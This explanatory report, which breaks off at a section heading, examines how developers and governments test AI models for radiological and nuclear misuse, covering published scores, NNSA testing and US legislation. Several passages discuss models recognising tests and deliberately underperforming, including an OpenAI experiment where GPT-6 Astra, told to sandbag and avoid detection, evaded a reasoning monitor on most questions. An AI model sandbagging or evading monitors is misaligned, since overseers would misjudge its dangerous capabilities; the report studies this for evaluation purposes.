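Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, describes two ways it can spoil a capability test. The model may deliberately underperform, or it may use its knowledge of the test to cheat. In a test for nuclear misuse, underperformance is the greater worry because it would make a dangerous model look safe.

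Recent models recognise tests fairly often, and some act on it. The forum writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic got these numbers by having one AI system examine the model's internal activity and another score the findings. As cheema points out, the company said little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it made the results look better, worse or much the same.

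Other work suggests that suspecting a test can affect a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), which tests the safety of models that control simulated robots, examined models' written reasoning during hazardous tasks. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-exchange tasks, but in only 6 per cent of those that required continued control of a robot. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others.

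Awareness may not fully explain that difference, since the tasks that look most like tests may also look most obviously dangerous. In one episode the model reasoned that the right response in a test might be to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. Overall, *SayDo* found that awareness had no systematic influence on outcomes. The lower rate of suspicion in the longer tasks is mildly encouraging for test designers, because it suggests that models are less suspicious when doing realistic work.

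The 43 per cent and the 19 per cent should not be compared directly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A model may rarely mention a test in its reasoning and still have a clear internal signal that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

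Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of how models behave, such as whether they follow unsafe instructions, and much less concerns whether they deliberately underperform on tests of knowledge. But a multiple-choice question about nuclear topics is very easy to recognise as a test, so testers should assume that the model recognises it and check whether this changes its answers.

Evaluators can check whether a model is holding back on a test with little effort and without any hazardous text. They can give it the same decay calculation twice, once as a student's homework and once under a heading that announces an evaluation of weapons risk. The physics is identical, so a lower score under the heading would mean that the model was responding to the heading. The comparison would miss a model that took both versions for tests and held back on both, which is why *Evaluation Awareness Is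 Not One Capability* recommends varying the format and rewriting questions to resemble ordinary use. Developers, unlike outsiders, can also alter a model's internal activity during a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which this made the model behave more as it would in normal use. If a model's score on nuclear questions rose sharply after such a change, the original low score would be very weak evidence that it lacked the capability.

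## What have published tests asked and found?

Probably the fullest public account of a radiological and nuclear test dates from February 2025, when OpenAI released deep research, a product that searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI gave the model two sets of multiple-choice questions and published the results. Later models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date, but they are a good example of how much can be concluded from a published score.

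### OpenAI's two question sets

The first set had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing subjects that matter for nonproliferation. The second had 87 harder questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, connections between fields, and calculation. OpenAI describes this material as unclassified but potentially sensitive. The second set broadly covered radiation exposure and dispersal, sabotage, the acquisition of material, enrichment, and weapons, so it touched on all four outcomes that "radiological and nuclear" can refer to. (OpenAI says there were nine topics but lists ten.) Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote both sets, and neither had ever been online.

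On the first set, the released version of deep research with web browsing scored about 3 percentage points higher than o1, an earlier OpenAI model. All the models except the older GPT-4o had similar scores. On the second set, deep research scored 74 per cent, the highest of any model tested.

The released version scored highest, which is slightly surprising because it had refused to answer some of the written biology questions. Its safety training evidently did not stop it from choosing answers in this test. This makes the score a more useful measure of capability, and answering isn't necessarily a failure of the safeguards, because a letter from A to D gives an attacker very little help.

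OpenAI concluded that deep research "cannot meaningfully assist in the development of radiological or nuclear weapons". It added that it could not assess certain steps because it had used no classified information, and that a comprehensive test would require the US Department of Energy's help. It also cited the physical barriers to making a weapon.

The scores do little to support this conclusion, because OpenAI did not say what score would have changed it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI compared the results with thresholds for medium and high risk, but it gave neither a threshold nor a separate risk rating for radiological and nuclear threats. It rated deep research "medium" for CBRN as a whole, but that rating came from the biological tests, so someone who saw only the summary would have learned nothing about nuclear risk.

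A model that correctly answers 74 per cent of a specialist's hard questions clearly knows a good deal, so OpenAI's conclusion must rest mostly on the physical barriers and on the difference between passing an exam and helping someone carry out a project. OpenAI may well have been right about both, but the exam doesn't test either. For biology, the company also asked outside experts to question the model at length and judge whether an average novice could succeed with its help. It reported no such exercise for radiological or nuclear threats.

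### How much can 87 questions show?

A score of 74 per cent on 87 questions is about 64 correct answers. If the questions were a random sample of those a specialist might have written, the 95 per cent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26/87) ≈ 0.092,

or about 9 points either way. The result is therefore consistent with a model that would get anything from 65 to 83 per cent of such questions right.

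OpenAI calculates its confidence intervals differently. It measures how much the model's answers vary across repeated attempts at the same questions and treats the questions as fixed, so the intervals don't reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions. OpenAI acknowledges that the method can understate uncertainty for very small question sets.

Guessing may also have raised the scores. With four options per question, a model that could answer 65 per cent of the questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score about 74 per cent.

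The set is much too small to support a finding on any one topic. If the questions were spread evenly over ten topics, each would have about nine. A model that got seven of nine right would score 78 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 45 to 94 per cent. OpenAI gave one score for the whole set and made no claims about individual topics. That score cannot show whether the model knew more about dirty bombs or about nuclear weapons, which is one of the first things a policymaker would want to know.

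The 3-point lead over o1 on the larger set is also weak evidence of progress, since it amounts to about seven questions out of 222. Suppose the two models disagreed on 37 questions, with deep research right on 22 and o1 on 15. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time.

The most serious omission is a human baseline. OpenAI had human baselines for several of its biology tests, and they change how the scores can be interpreted. On a test of tacit biological knowledge, deep research scored up to 72 per cent, above the 63 per cent that OpenAI treated as strong performance for someone with a PhD but below the 80 per cent that experts reached by consensus. On a test of repairing laboratory procedures, it scored only 28 per cent, against 42 per cent for the median expert.

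The 74 per cent score on the nuclear questions has no baseline for comparison. It would be rather alarming if nuclear engineers with web access scored 50 per cent, but much less so if they scored 95 per cent. A baseline from amateurs with a search engine would be even more useful, because they are closer to the people a model might help.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates three models on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, and on AI self-improvement. The capability assessment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers the same three areas and includes no radiological or nuclear test. The card reports ten of OpenAI's own biological tests, two of which the company is retiring, and an outside evaluation by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

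This is consistent with OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to stop tracking nuclear and radiological risks as a main category. The company may still use Hecla's questions internally, or may have replaced them with something better. But outsiders can't tell whether the 74 per cent score has risen as models have improved enormously at mathematics and science.

A small unclassified exam reveals little about a model's absolute weapons risk and may give false reassurance. It works better for measuring change, because two models can answer exactly the same questions. Suppose a newer model got 83 of the 87 questions right, including 21 that OpenAI's deep research had missed, but got two wrong that deep research had answered correctly. Chance would be a very poor explanation for that difference. The result wouldn't show that the newer model was dangerous, but it would give OpenAI and everyone else reason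 to re-examine the old conclusion.

A rerun would need to account for refusals, as one of Astra's biology results shows. On what appears to be the same tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI reports a score of 63 per cent for Astra, lower than deep research scored 19 months earlier. The score was lower because Astra refused many of the questions, not because it knew less. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. The true figure is presumably somewhere in this wide range. If OpenAI published an unadjusted nuclear score for Astra, it could easily look like a decline in capability.

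Sabotage is the only outcome that still gets some indirect attention. OpenAI's worst-case cyber scenarios for Astra include disrupting industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure, which could cover a nuclear plant. Astra is also the first model to reach the company's highest level of cyber capability, but the tests behind that rating mostly involved ordinary software such as browsers and operating systems. The results give nuclear operators a reason to pay attention, but they don't measure what the model could do to a reactor.

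### Google's expert judgements

Google relies more on expert opinion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes multiple-choice tests, open-ended questions and red teaming, in which experts probe a model for harmful behaviour. The report gives multiple-choice scores only for biology and chemistry. The main evidence on radiological and nuclear threats comes from red teaming and an outside evaluation.

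For the red teaming, experts divided each scenario into stages, each with a short summary of what someone could find out using only the internet. They then tried to get information from the model that would give a particular kind of attacker an advantage over that baseline. This is closer to measuring uplift than an exam is, because the model gets no credit for repeating what is already easy to find.

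Google's experts found minimal uplift in all four CBRN fields for people with low to medium resources. In the radiological field, as in biology and chemistry, the model mostly just saved time. It could summarise public information quickly but left out necessary detail or got multi-step procedures wrong. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, but contained little that was not already on the web.

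This finding is less reassuring than "minimal uplift" sounds, because the reassurance depends heavily on the baseline. If an expert wrote the internet-only summary, it may include material that an amateur would never have found or recognised as important, and the comparison would then understate how much the model would help an amateur. Fissile material is still hard to get, and that may be the better reason for thinking the risk is low.

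One or more outside evaluators, whom Google does not name, rated Gemini 3 Pro's radiological and nuclear misuse potential as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. They thought its answers were not actionable or complete enough to provide significant uplift. Google says this was consistent with its own evaluations. The overall conclusions do agree, but Google's experts had described the nuclear answers as generally actionable, while the outside evaluators considered actionability a weakness. The two groups may have asked different questions, or the outside evaluators may have been averaging over the radiological and nuclear answers, but Google published too little to tell.

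It gives no number of experts, scenarios or attempts for this work, but in the same document it reports that the model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in one set and none of 13 in another. Some of this difference in reporting is understandable, since a detailed account of which nuclear questions the model answered well could be hazardous, but publishing the number of experts would disclose nothing about weapons.

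Google has also changed its standard. It uses alert thresholds to warn that a model may be approaching a critical level. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level too. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, but by then Google had revised its framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm. The revision may be an improvement, but because of it, the two results don't establish a trend.

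The threshold had been reached again by August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a short model card that refers readers to a longer report, says the model gave experts a modest uplift over the web in red teaming. Some experts obtained accurate and actionable information for every stage of both scenarios they tested. Google still placed the model below the critical level, because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. This argument is reasonable, since an amateur presumably couldn't have steered the model as well. But a few strong results matter more than the average if attackers can learn what the successful experts did.

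The card gives a single verdict for CBRN. The exercise had only two scenarios, so it probably covered at most two of the four kinds of weapon, and Google does not say which. If it chose biology and chemistry, the result gives no information about radiological or nuclear misuse. Google also concluded that the model had not reached the lower Tracked Capability Level, where a dirty bomb would most naturally belong, saying the model lacked the depth to complete "priority harm journeys". But some experts succeeded at every stage of both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion unless the two levels use different scenarios.

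(Gemini 3.7 Flash is not Google's newest model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon that the company updated in October 2026.)

### xAI and a benchmark with a misleading name

In August 2025, xAI explained why it had not tested Grok 4 for radiological or nuclear capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) does not repeat those reasons. Its "CBRN" section begins by naming all four kinds of weapon, but every test in it is about biology or chemistry. xAI says it emphasizes biological weapons because they probably have the greatest potential scale of harm. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't explain why there are no nuclear questions at all.

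Outside evaluators also tested which requests an early version of Grok 4.20 would refuse, in a variety of fields and with a focus on catastrophic risk. They may have included nuclear requests, though xAI doesn't say so. Even if they did, the tests measured the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a popular public benchmark, has no nuclear or radiological section despite its name. OpenAI describes it as 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. xAI used the biology and chemistry questions for its CBRN assessment. Grok 4.20 got 91 per cent of the biology questions and 90 per cent of the chemistry questions right, compared with human baselines of 61 and 43 per cent. A company can therefore report a WMDP score under "CBRN" without asking the model any questions about radiation.

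The lack of a public nuclear test matters most for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can run WMDP on it the same day and compare it with other models on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Outsiders can't do this with Hecla because its questions are private. A public nuclear equivalent of WMDP would probably be either hazardous or too general to measure much, so a better compromise would be to keep the questions private and let several developers use them.

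OpenAI has also used WMDP to test how far a low score can be trusted. It told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on 400 of the questions, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A second AI system then checked the models' reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of the questions that Sol had deliberately failed, but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

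Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, so the experiment is not evidence that the model underperforms by choice. But a nuclear exam with the same format would have the same weakness. The February 2025 scores are probably more reliable on this point than new scores would be, because the models tested then were less able to hide their reasoning.

### What each developer disclosed

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' tests, lists three kinds of methodological detail in one company's account of its cyber tests: the set-up, including the tools the model had; the benchmarks, with other models' performance for comparison; and the quantitative measures. None of the developers' model reports discussed here covers all three in the same detail for its nuclear tests. OpenAI came closest in 2025, reporting the size of the question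 sets, who wrote them, the use of browsing and a score. Google described its methods for Gemini 3 Pro but gave no figures for the radiological and nuclear part.

Amazon's study of novices is more informative about uplift than any of these, but it did not cover weapon design, which Hecla's questions did. (Anthropic relies on the NNSA for its nuclear testing, so its results depend on what the government allows it to publish.)

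| Developer and model | Date | Radiological or nuclear test | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research | February 2025 | 222 general and 87 expert multiple-choice questions | Author, broad topics, a 3-point lead over o1 on the first set and 74 per cent on the second. No human baseline |
| xAI, Grok 4 | August 2025 | None | Its reasons for not testing |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Expert red teaming and an outside evaluation | Separate findings in words, and a "moderate" rating for misuse potential. No scores or number of experts |
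| Amazon, an unreleased model | 2026 | Novices' plans, with and without the model | Criteria, group sizes and results for each field. Material uplift in the radiological field only |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | None under its CBRN heading | Biology and chemistry scores |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Unclear from the model card | One verdict for all of CBRN: alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
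| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None in its capability assessment | Results for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |

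## What does testing by governments add, and what can outsiders learn from it?

When OpenAI published its nuclear scores in 2025, it said that a comprehensive test would need the US Department of Energy's help. Anthropic already had that help, as the department's NNSA had started testing Claude models in 2024. Both have described how they organised the work, but neither has published the results.

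### How the NNSA tested Claude

The testing began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios, Anthropic believes this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, and used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. The agency later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

In most outside testing, experts log in to a company's system, where the company can see what they type. That would not work here, because a weapons scientist's question may itself contain Restricted Data. NNSA staff therefore tested the model in a secure environment, where Anthropic presumably could not read the conversations.

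After a year of this, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", which are signs that a conversation is about developing weapons and not about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could use, and Anthropic built its classifier from it. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the agency couldn't simply read real conversations to see what people ask.

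A list of warning signs doesn't show how well Claude did. Anthropic didn't disclose the pilot's findings, though it may have received more than it has described. It told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. It later offered other AI companies its approach to building the classifier, which is useful but is not the same as sharing the findings.

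### What a cleared tester can settle

Suppose a court seals the terms of forty settlements, and a model reads all the public documents in each case and guesses the sum. A law professor could judge whether the model's reasoning was sensible, but only someone with the sealed files could check its guesses. Twelve exact matches would be alarming, but the professor would have no way of knowing about them.

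Nuclear testers with security clearances have access to classified files, so they can grade a surprising answer that contradicts the public literature and recognise when a model has combined public facts into something secret. They can also write questions about steps that no unclassified test may mention. In the earlier example of an eight-step task, testers who asked about the three secret steps could tell apart two models with identical scores on the public ones.

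Such testers can also check Khlaaf's argument that a model cannot reveal nuclear secrets it was never trained on. They know the secrets and can look for them in the model's answers, which people outside government cannot do. Classified information about threats also helps, because it shows what real groups and governments are attempting and where they get stuck.

Even when testers have security clearances, conversations between experts and a model are weak evidence of uplift. To measure uplift, the government would need participants who know nothing about weapons but are cleared to see whatever the model produces. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory cleared its inexperienced physicists for the Nth Country Experiment for much the same reason, but it had only three of them, and a reasonably precise uplift study needs hundreds of participants.

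Secret results also go out of date as fast as public ones. The two models in the pilot are now several generations old, so findings about them would be poor evidence about the Claude models of late 2026.

### What American policy has required

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 24, 2024) made this kind of testing a standing instruction and divided the work between two departments. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological, chemical and other non-nuclear risks, and the Energy Department would lead tests for nuclear risks.

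The instructions gave the NNSA 120 days to seek the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, using Restricted Data and classified threat information where necessary. It also had to maintain automated tests and an interface for human red teamers. The Energy Department had 180 days to complete its first evaluations, each within 30 days of receiving a model. It had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might improve their performance. Testing modified versions guards against mistaking a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

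Within 270 days, and every year after that, the department had to send the President a summary of its findings, a recommendation on whether anything needed fixing, and a statement on whether its methods were adequate. The last requirement is welcome, because testers seldom have to assess their own methods. Agencies also had to share results with the Commerce institute within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. In November 2024 the institute set up an inter-agency task force called TRAINS to coordinate this kind of testing, including in radiological and nuclear security.

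The deadlines for the first evaluations and the first report fell in April and July 2025, after President Trump took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on January 20, 2025. But he left the memorandum in place for more than 16 months. Under its terms, the Energy Department should have sent the White House at least one assessment, though nobody was required to publish it.

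The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, rescinded and replaced the Biden memorandum. Its public text contains no instruction to test models for nuclear or radiological risks and doesn't mention TRAINS. The closest provision has the Energy Secretary and others form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, but their purpose is to secure American AI technology against attack and theft.

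Trump also ordered a classified annex, due within 90 days, by early September. Nuclear-risk testing of AI models may continue under that annex or under the department's ordinary powers, or it may have stopped. Testing with Anthropic began in April 2024 and ran for a year, past both Trump's inauguration and the pilot's planned end. Outsiders now know less about the government's intentions than they did in 2024, when the instruction was public.

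Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

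Nuclear risk is not part of that process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers based only on their cyber capability, and the Energy Secretary is not among the officials the order names to run it. A model that was excellent at weapons physics but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The strongest models tend to be good at many things, so most would probably reach the government anyway, but the people examining them would not be looking for nuclear risk.

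The Commerce Department's institute is unlikely to fill the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 allowing it to test their models for national security risks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, but did not include every frontier developer or make the testing transparent to the public. The Service's description lists no risk domains.

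The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

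### The ATOMIC Act

A president can withdraw a memorandum at any time, so a law would give the NNSA's testing a firmer basis. In July 2026, Representatives Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Sara Jacobs (D-California) introduced a bill for this purpose, the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act.

*Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an Energy Department programme that would use the national laboratories to test the most advanced models. Developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to provide secure access and technical information, and the government would have to protect their trade secrets. The department would report to Congress within a year and send annual updates after that. The programme would last seven years.

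Maloy's military legislative assistant, Andrew Caprio, told Deseret News (2026) that the bill's programme is research and "not putting guardrails on it", and that lawmakers would discuss restrictions later. Leaving out restrictions makes the bill easier to pass, but it also means a bad result would not by itself delay a model's release.

Deseret News also summarises the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident", which includes a model generating Restricted Data or giving assistance likely to serve the unlawful development, acquisition or use of a nuclear weapon or nuclear material. The definition also covers loss of control over weapons or facilities, unauthorised access by terrorists or foreign adversaries, and "scheming behavior" relating to weapons, materials or facilities. The programme would therefore study harmful behaviour by the models themselves as well as misuse by people.

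The bill's definition may not cover dirty bombs. "Nuclear material" usually means uranium, plutonium and thorium, whereas the radioactive sources in hospitals and factories mostly contain other materials. The Biden memorandum, by contrast, named radiological risks. If the laboratories are meant to test for dispersal too, adding "or radioactive material" to the bill could settle the matter.

The bill is still at an early stage. The official record of the U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9965, introduced in the House on July 27. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reports that it then went before the Science, Space and Technology Committee. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce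 it.

The same deadline applies to a broader Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025 to create a general AI evaluation programme in the Energy Department, because of concerns about civil liberties and jobs as well as security.

Even if the ATOMIC Act became law immediately, its first report might not arrive until the end of 2027. A yearly report on trends could help Congress decide what to fund, but it would come too late to influence most decisions about whether to release a model.

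### Who is left out?

The $2 billion threshold excludes small developers. Deseret News describes it slightly differently from Jacobs's office, as a choice between that level of investment and an enormous amount of computing power. The bill defines advanced AI as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the computing used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text.

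A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion units of text, would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the threshold. It could still be very good at physics, especially if it was trained on a larger model's outputs.

Caprio regards that kind of learning as a reason not to worry. He told Deseret News that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its model on millions of answers from American models, and predicted that testing the large developers would effectively test the smaller ones too. He is partly right, because a model can pick up abilities from the answers it copies. But it also learns from other data, and it may not refuse the requests that the original model refuses. Caprio also said, wrongly, that DeepSeek's model doesn't really process anything and can't take in new information. A model trained this way works like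 any other and can read documents it has never seen.

American law also gives the government little power over a developer in another country. This matters less if the developer releases open-weight models, because the NNSA can run them on its own computers without asking. It can remove the refusals, train the models further and repeat the tests as often as it likes, without the developer observing. The Biden memorandum directed the agency to prepare the technical and legal means to bring open-weight models into its facilities.

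If testers found after release that an open-weight model was dangerous, nobody could recall the copies. The people who guard nuclear material could still use the finding to improve their defences, and it would give some idea of what the next such model might do.

A foreign model that people can use only through its developer's website is much harder to test. Every question would go to a foreign company's servers, so cleared staff could ask only the same unclassified questions as everyone else.

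### What a reader can infer from Anthropic's statements

Anthropic has disclosed a fair amount about its arrangement with the NNSA but almost nothing about what the agency found. Readers can be confident that qualified people examined at least two models for about a year and learned enough to describe a worrying conversation. The public record doesn't show whether the testers had a version without refusals, how well it did, what result would have counted as dangerous, or whether Claude ever produced a secret.

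It is unclear how much of the testing concerned dirty bombs. Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke to Axios of "nuclear or radiological risks", but Anthropic says the evaluations are about nuclear proliferation and the indicators are about weapons development. Readers can't take reassurance from these descriptions about radiological dispersal, the field where Amazon's researchers found material uplift.

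One tempting inference is that Anthropic must have learned something alarming, or it wouldn't have built a classifier. Some invented numbers show how weak this is. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 per cent belief that the testers found a serious problem. If they did, Anthropic would build a classifier with 90 per cent probability. If they didn't, it might still do so with 60 per cent probability, because it wants safeguards ready before they are necessary. The chance of a serious problem, given that the classifier exists, is then

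(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27.

So the reader should move from 20 to 27 per cent, which is hardly a revelation.

Anthropic's continued release of models doesn't show that the results were fine, either. Nothing in the public descriptions indicates that the NNSA can stop a release, and the company might have received a worrying result and decided that its safeguards were sufficient.

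The government's silence about a test is not evidence of a bad result either. If the government announced every good result and withheld every bad one, people could infer a bad result from a missing announcement. To keep the bad results secret, it has to withhold the good ones too. This policy is sensible for protecting secrets, but it prevents the public from learning that a model is safe even when the government knows it is.

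### How could anyone vouch for a secret result?

Outsiders cannot check a secret pass mark, which is an obvious objection to this kind of testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises it about the new cyber tests, where the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The paper argues that without outside validation, nobody with the necessary expertise can catch mistakes. The NNSA is in a similar position, since its staff test the models and the agency controls what anyone else may know about the results.

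Secret tests can fail in all the ways that public ones can, and they are also exposed to political pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the Commerce Department's centre had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, and some critics fear that the government could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. (Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.)

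The cyber tests also show that the public may hear little about government testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised its voluntary framework by the beginning of August 2026 but kept it confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", which confirms only that a test took place.

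Officials can reply that the details would themselves be hazardous. They would be right about the questions, the answer key and the scores for individual steps. But the reply doesn't justify keeping the whole procedure secret. The NNSA could sign a public statement for every model it tests, giving:

- the exact version of the model and the dates of the tests;
- whether the testers had a version without refusals, and what tools it could use;
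- which of the four outcomes (dispersal, production of fissile material, weapons, and theft or sabotage) the tests covered;
- who set the pass mark, whether they did so before the tests, and whether it has changed since the last model;
- whether the developer provided everything the agency asked for.

None of these items depends on how well the model performed, so the agency could publish them every time without revealing a bad result. With them, readers could also have answered most of the questions that Anthropic's account leaves open.

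A verdict is harder to publish, because announcing that a model failed would tell attackers which one to use. The agency could wait until the developer fixes the problem, as security researchers often do with software flaws. That wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

The agency could also prove that it hadn't changed the pass mark after testing. Before testing, it would write down the standard, add a long random number, and publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if the file does. An inspector with a security clearance could later recompute the hash to confirm that the standard was the original one. Outsiders would learn nothing about the standard's content from the hash. This would deter cheating, but it wouldn't show that the standard was adequate.

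That requires someone independent to read it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

This fits cyber tests better than nuclear ones. The centres that know most about nuclear weapons are the weapons laboratories, which the NNSA sponsors, and the Energy Department's national laboratories helped build Anthropic's classifier. The laboratories are independent of the developer but not of the NNSA. As a reasonable compromise, a second laboratory that hadn't written the test could re-mark a sample of the answers. The NNSA could then publish how often the two agreed, which would give outsiders some indication of the quality of the marking without revealing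 anything about weapons.

Legislators can also read secret reports and question officials in closed session. The ATOMIC Act would be an improvement here, since the Biden memorandum required a report only to the President. Congress controls the agency's funding and can change the law. But few members could judge a technical test for themselves, and they would mostly hear the agency's own account of its work.

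Outsiders can learn some test results from government auditors. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes covert tests that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, ran in spring 2026 at a senator's request. The tests covered a conventional bomb and an attack on the electrical grid, not nuclear weapons. The office withheld its prompts, the instructions it received and which model produced which answer. But it reported that all four models supplied information that could be used in an attack, that each plan took less than 12 hours, and that outside experts found the results viable.

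A heavily redacted report can still convey a serious finding, but readers can't tell which product did worst or, from FedScoop's account, how much the auditors could have found with a search engine. A nuclear version would be harder to produce because the auditors would need the right clearances and the Energy Department would have to review the text before publication. The agency being examined would therefore have a say in what the public could read about it.

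Another government could test the same model independently. Britain has its own weapons scientists and has exchanged nuclear weapons information with the United States under a 1958 agreement. If the two countries wrote their tests separately and reached the same conclusion, outsiders would have better evidence than a statement from either government alone, and neither would have to publish its test questions.

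ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. The institute had also not received early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, although it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. None of these reports specifically concerns testing models for nuclear risks, where governments are usually even less willing to share.

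The European Union's code of practice covers radiological and nuclear risks but leaves most of the assessment to the developers who sign it. China has the expertise to test DeepSeek's models in secret. If it did, people elsewhere would know no more about those tests than they do about the NNSA's tests of Claude.

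## Can safeguards tell dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones?

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the NNSA to identify conversations about developing nuclear weapons. It also published accuracy figures, which developers rarely do for a nuclear safeguard. The figures are good, but they come from a small test. And because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is harmless, even a low error rate could mean that many of the flagged conversations are innocent.

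### How Anthropic and the NNSA built it

The work went roughly as follows:

1. After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic its list of risk indicators.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones from them, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
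4. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the label each prompt should have had.
5. Anthropic revised the classifier in response to the NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts let both sides keep their information secret. They contained no customer's words, and the NNSA could judge whether they were concerning without revealing anything classified.

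The classifier and its test were both based on the NNSA's advice, so the test mainly shows how well the classifier follows that advice. If real attackers ask questions that the NNSA's staff did not think of, the classifier could miss them and still get an excellent score. Anthropic also did not say whether the final scores came from fresh prompts or from prompts already used to improve the classifier, which tend to produce scores that are too high.

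### What 96 per cent accuracy means

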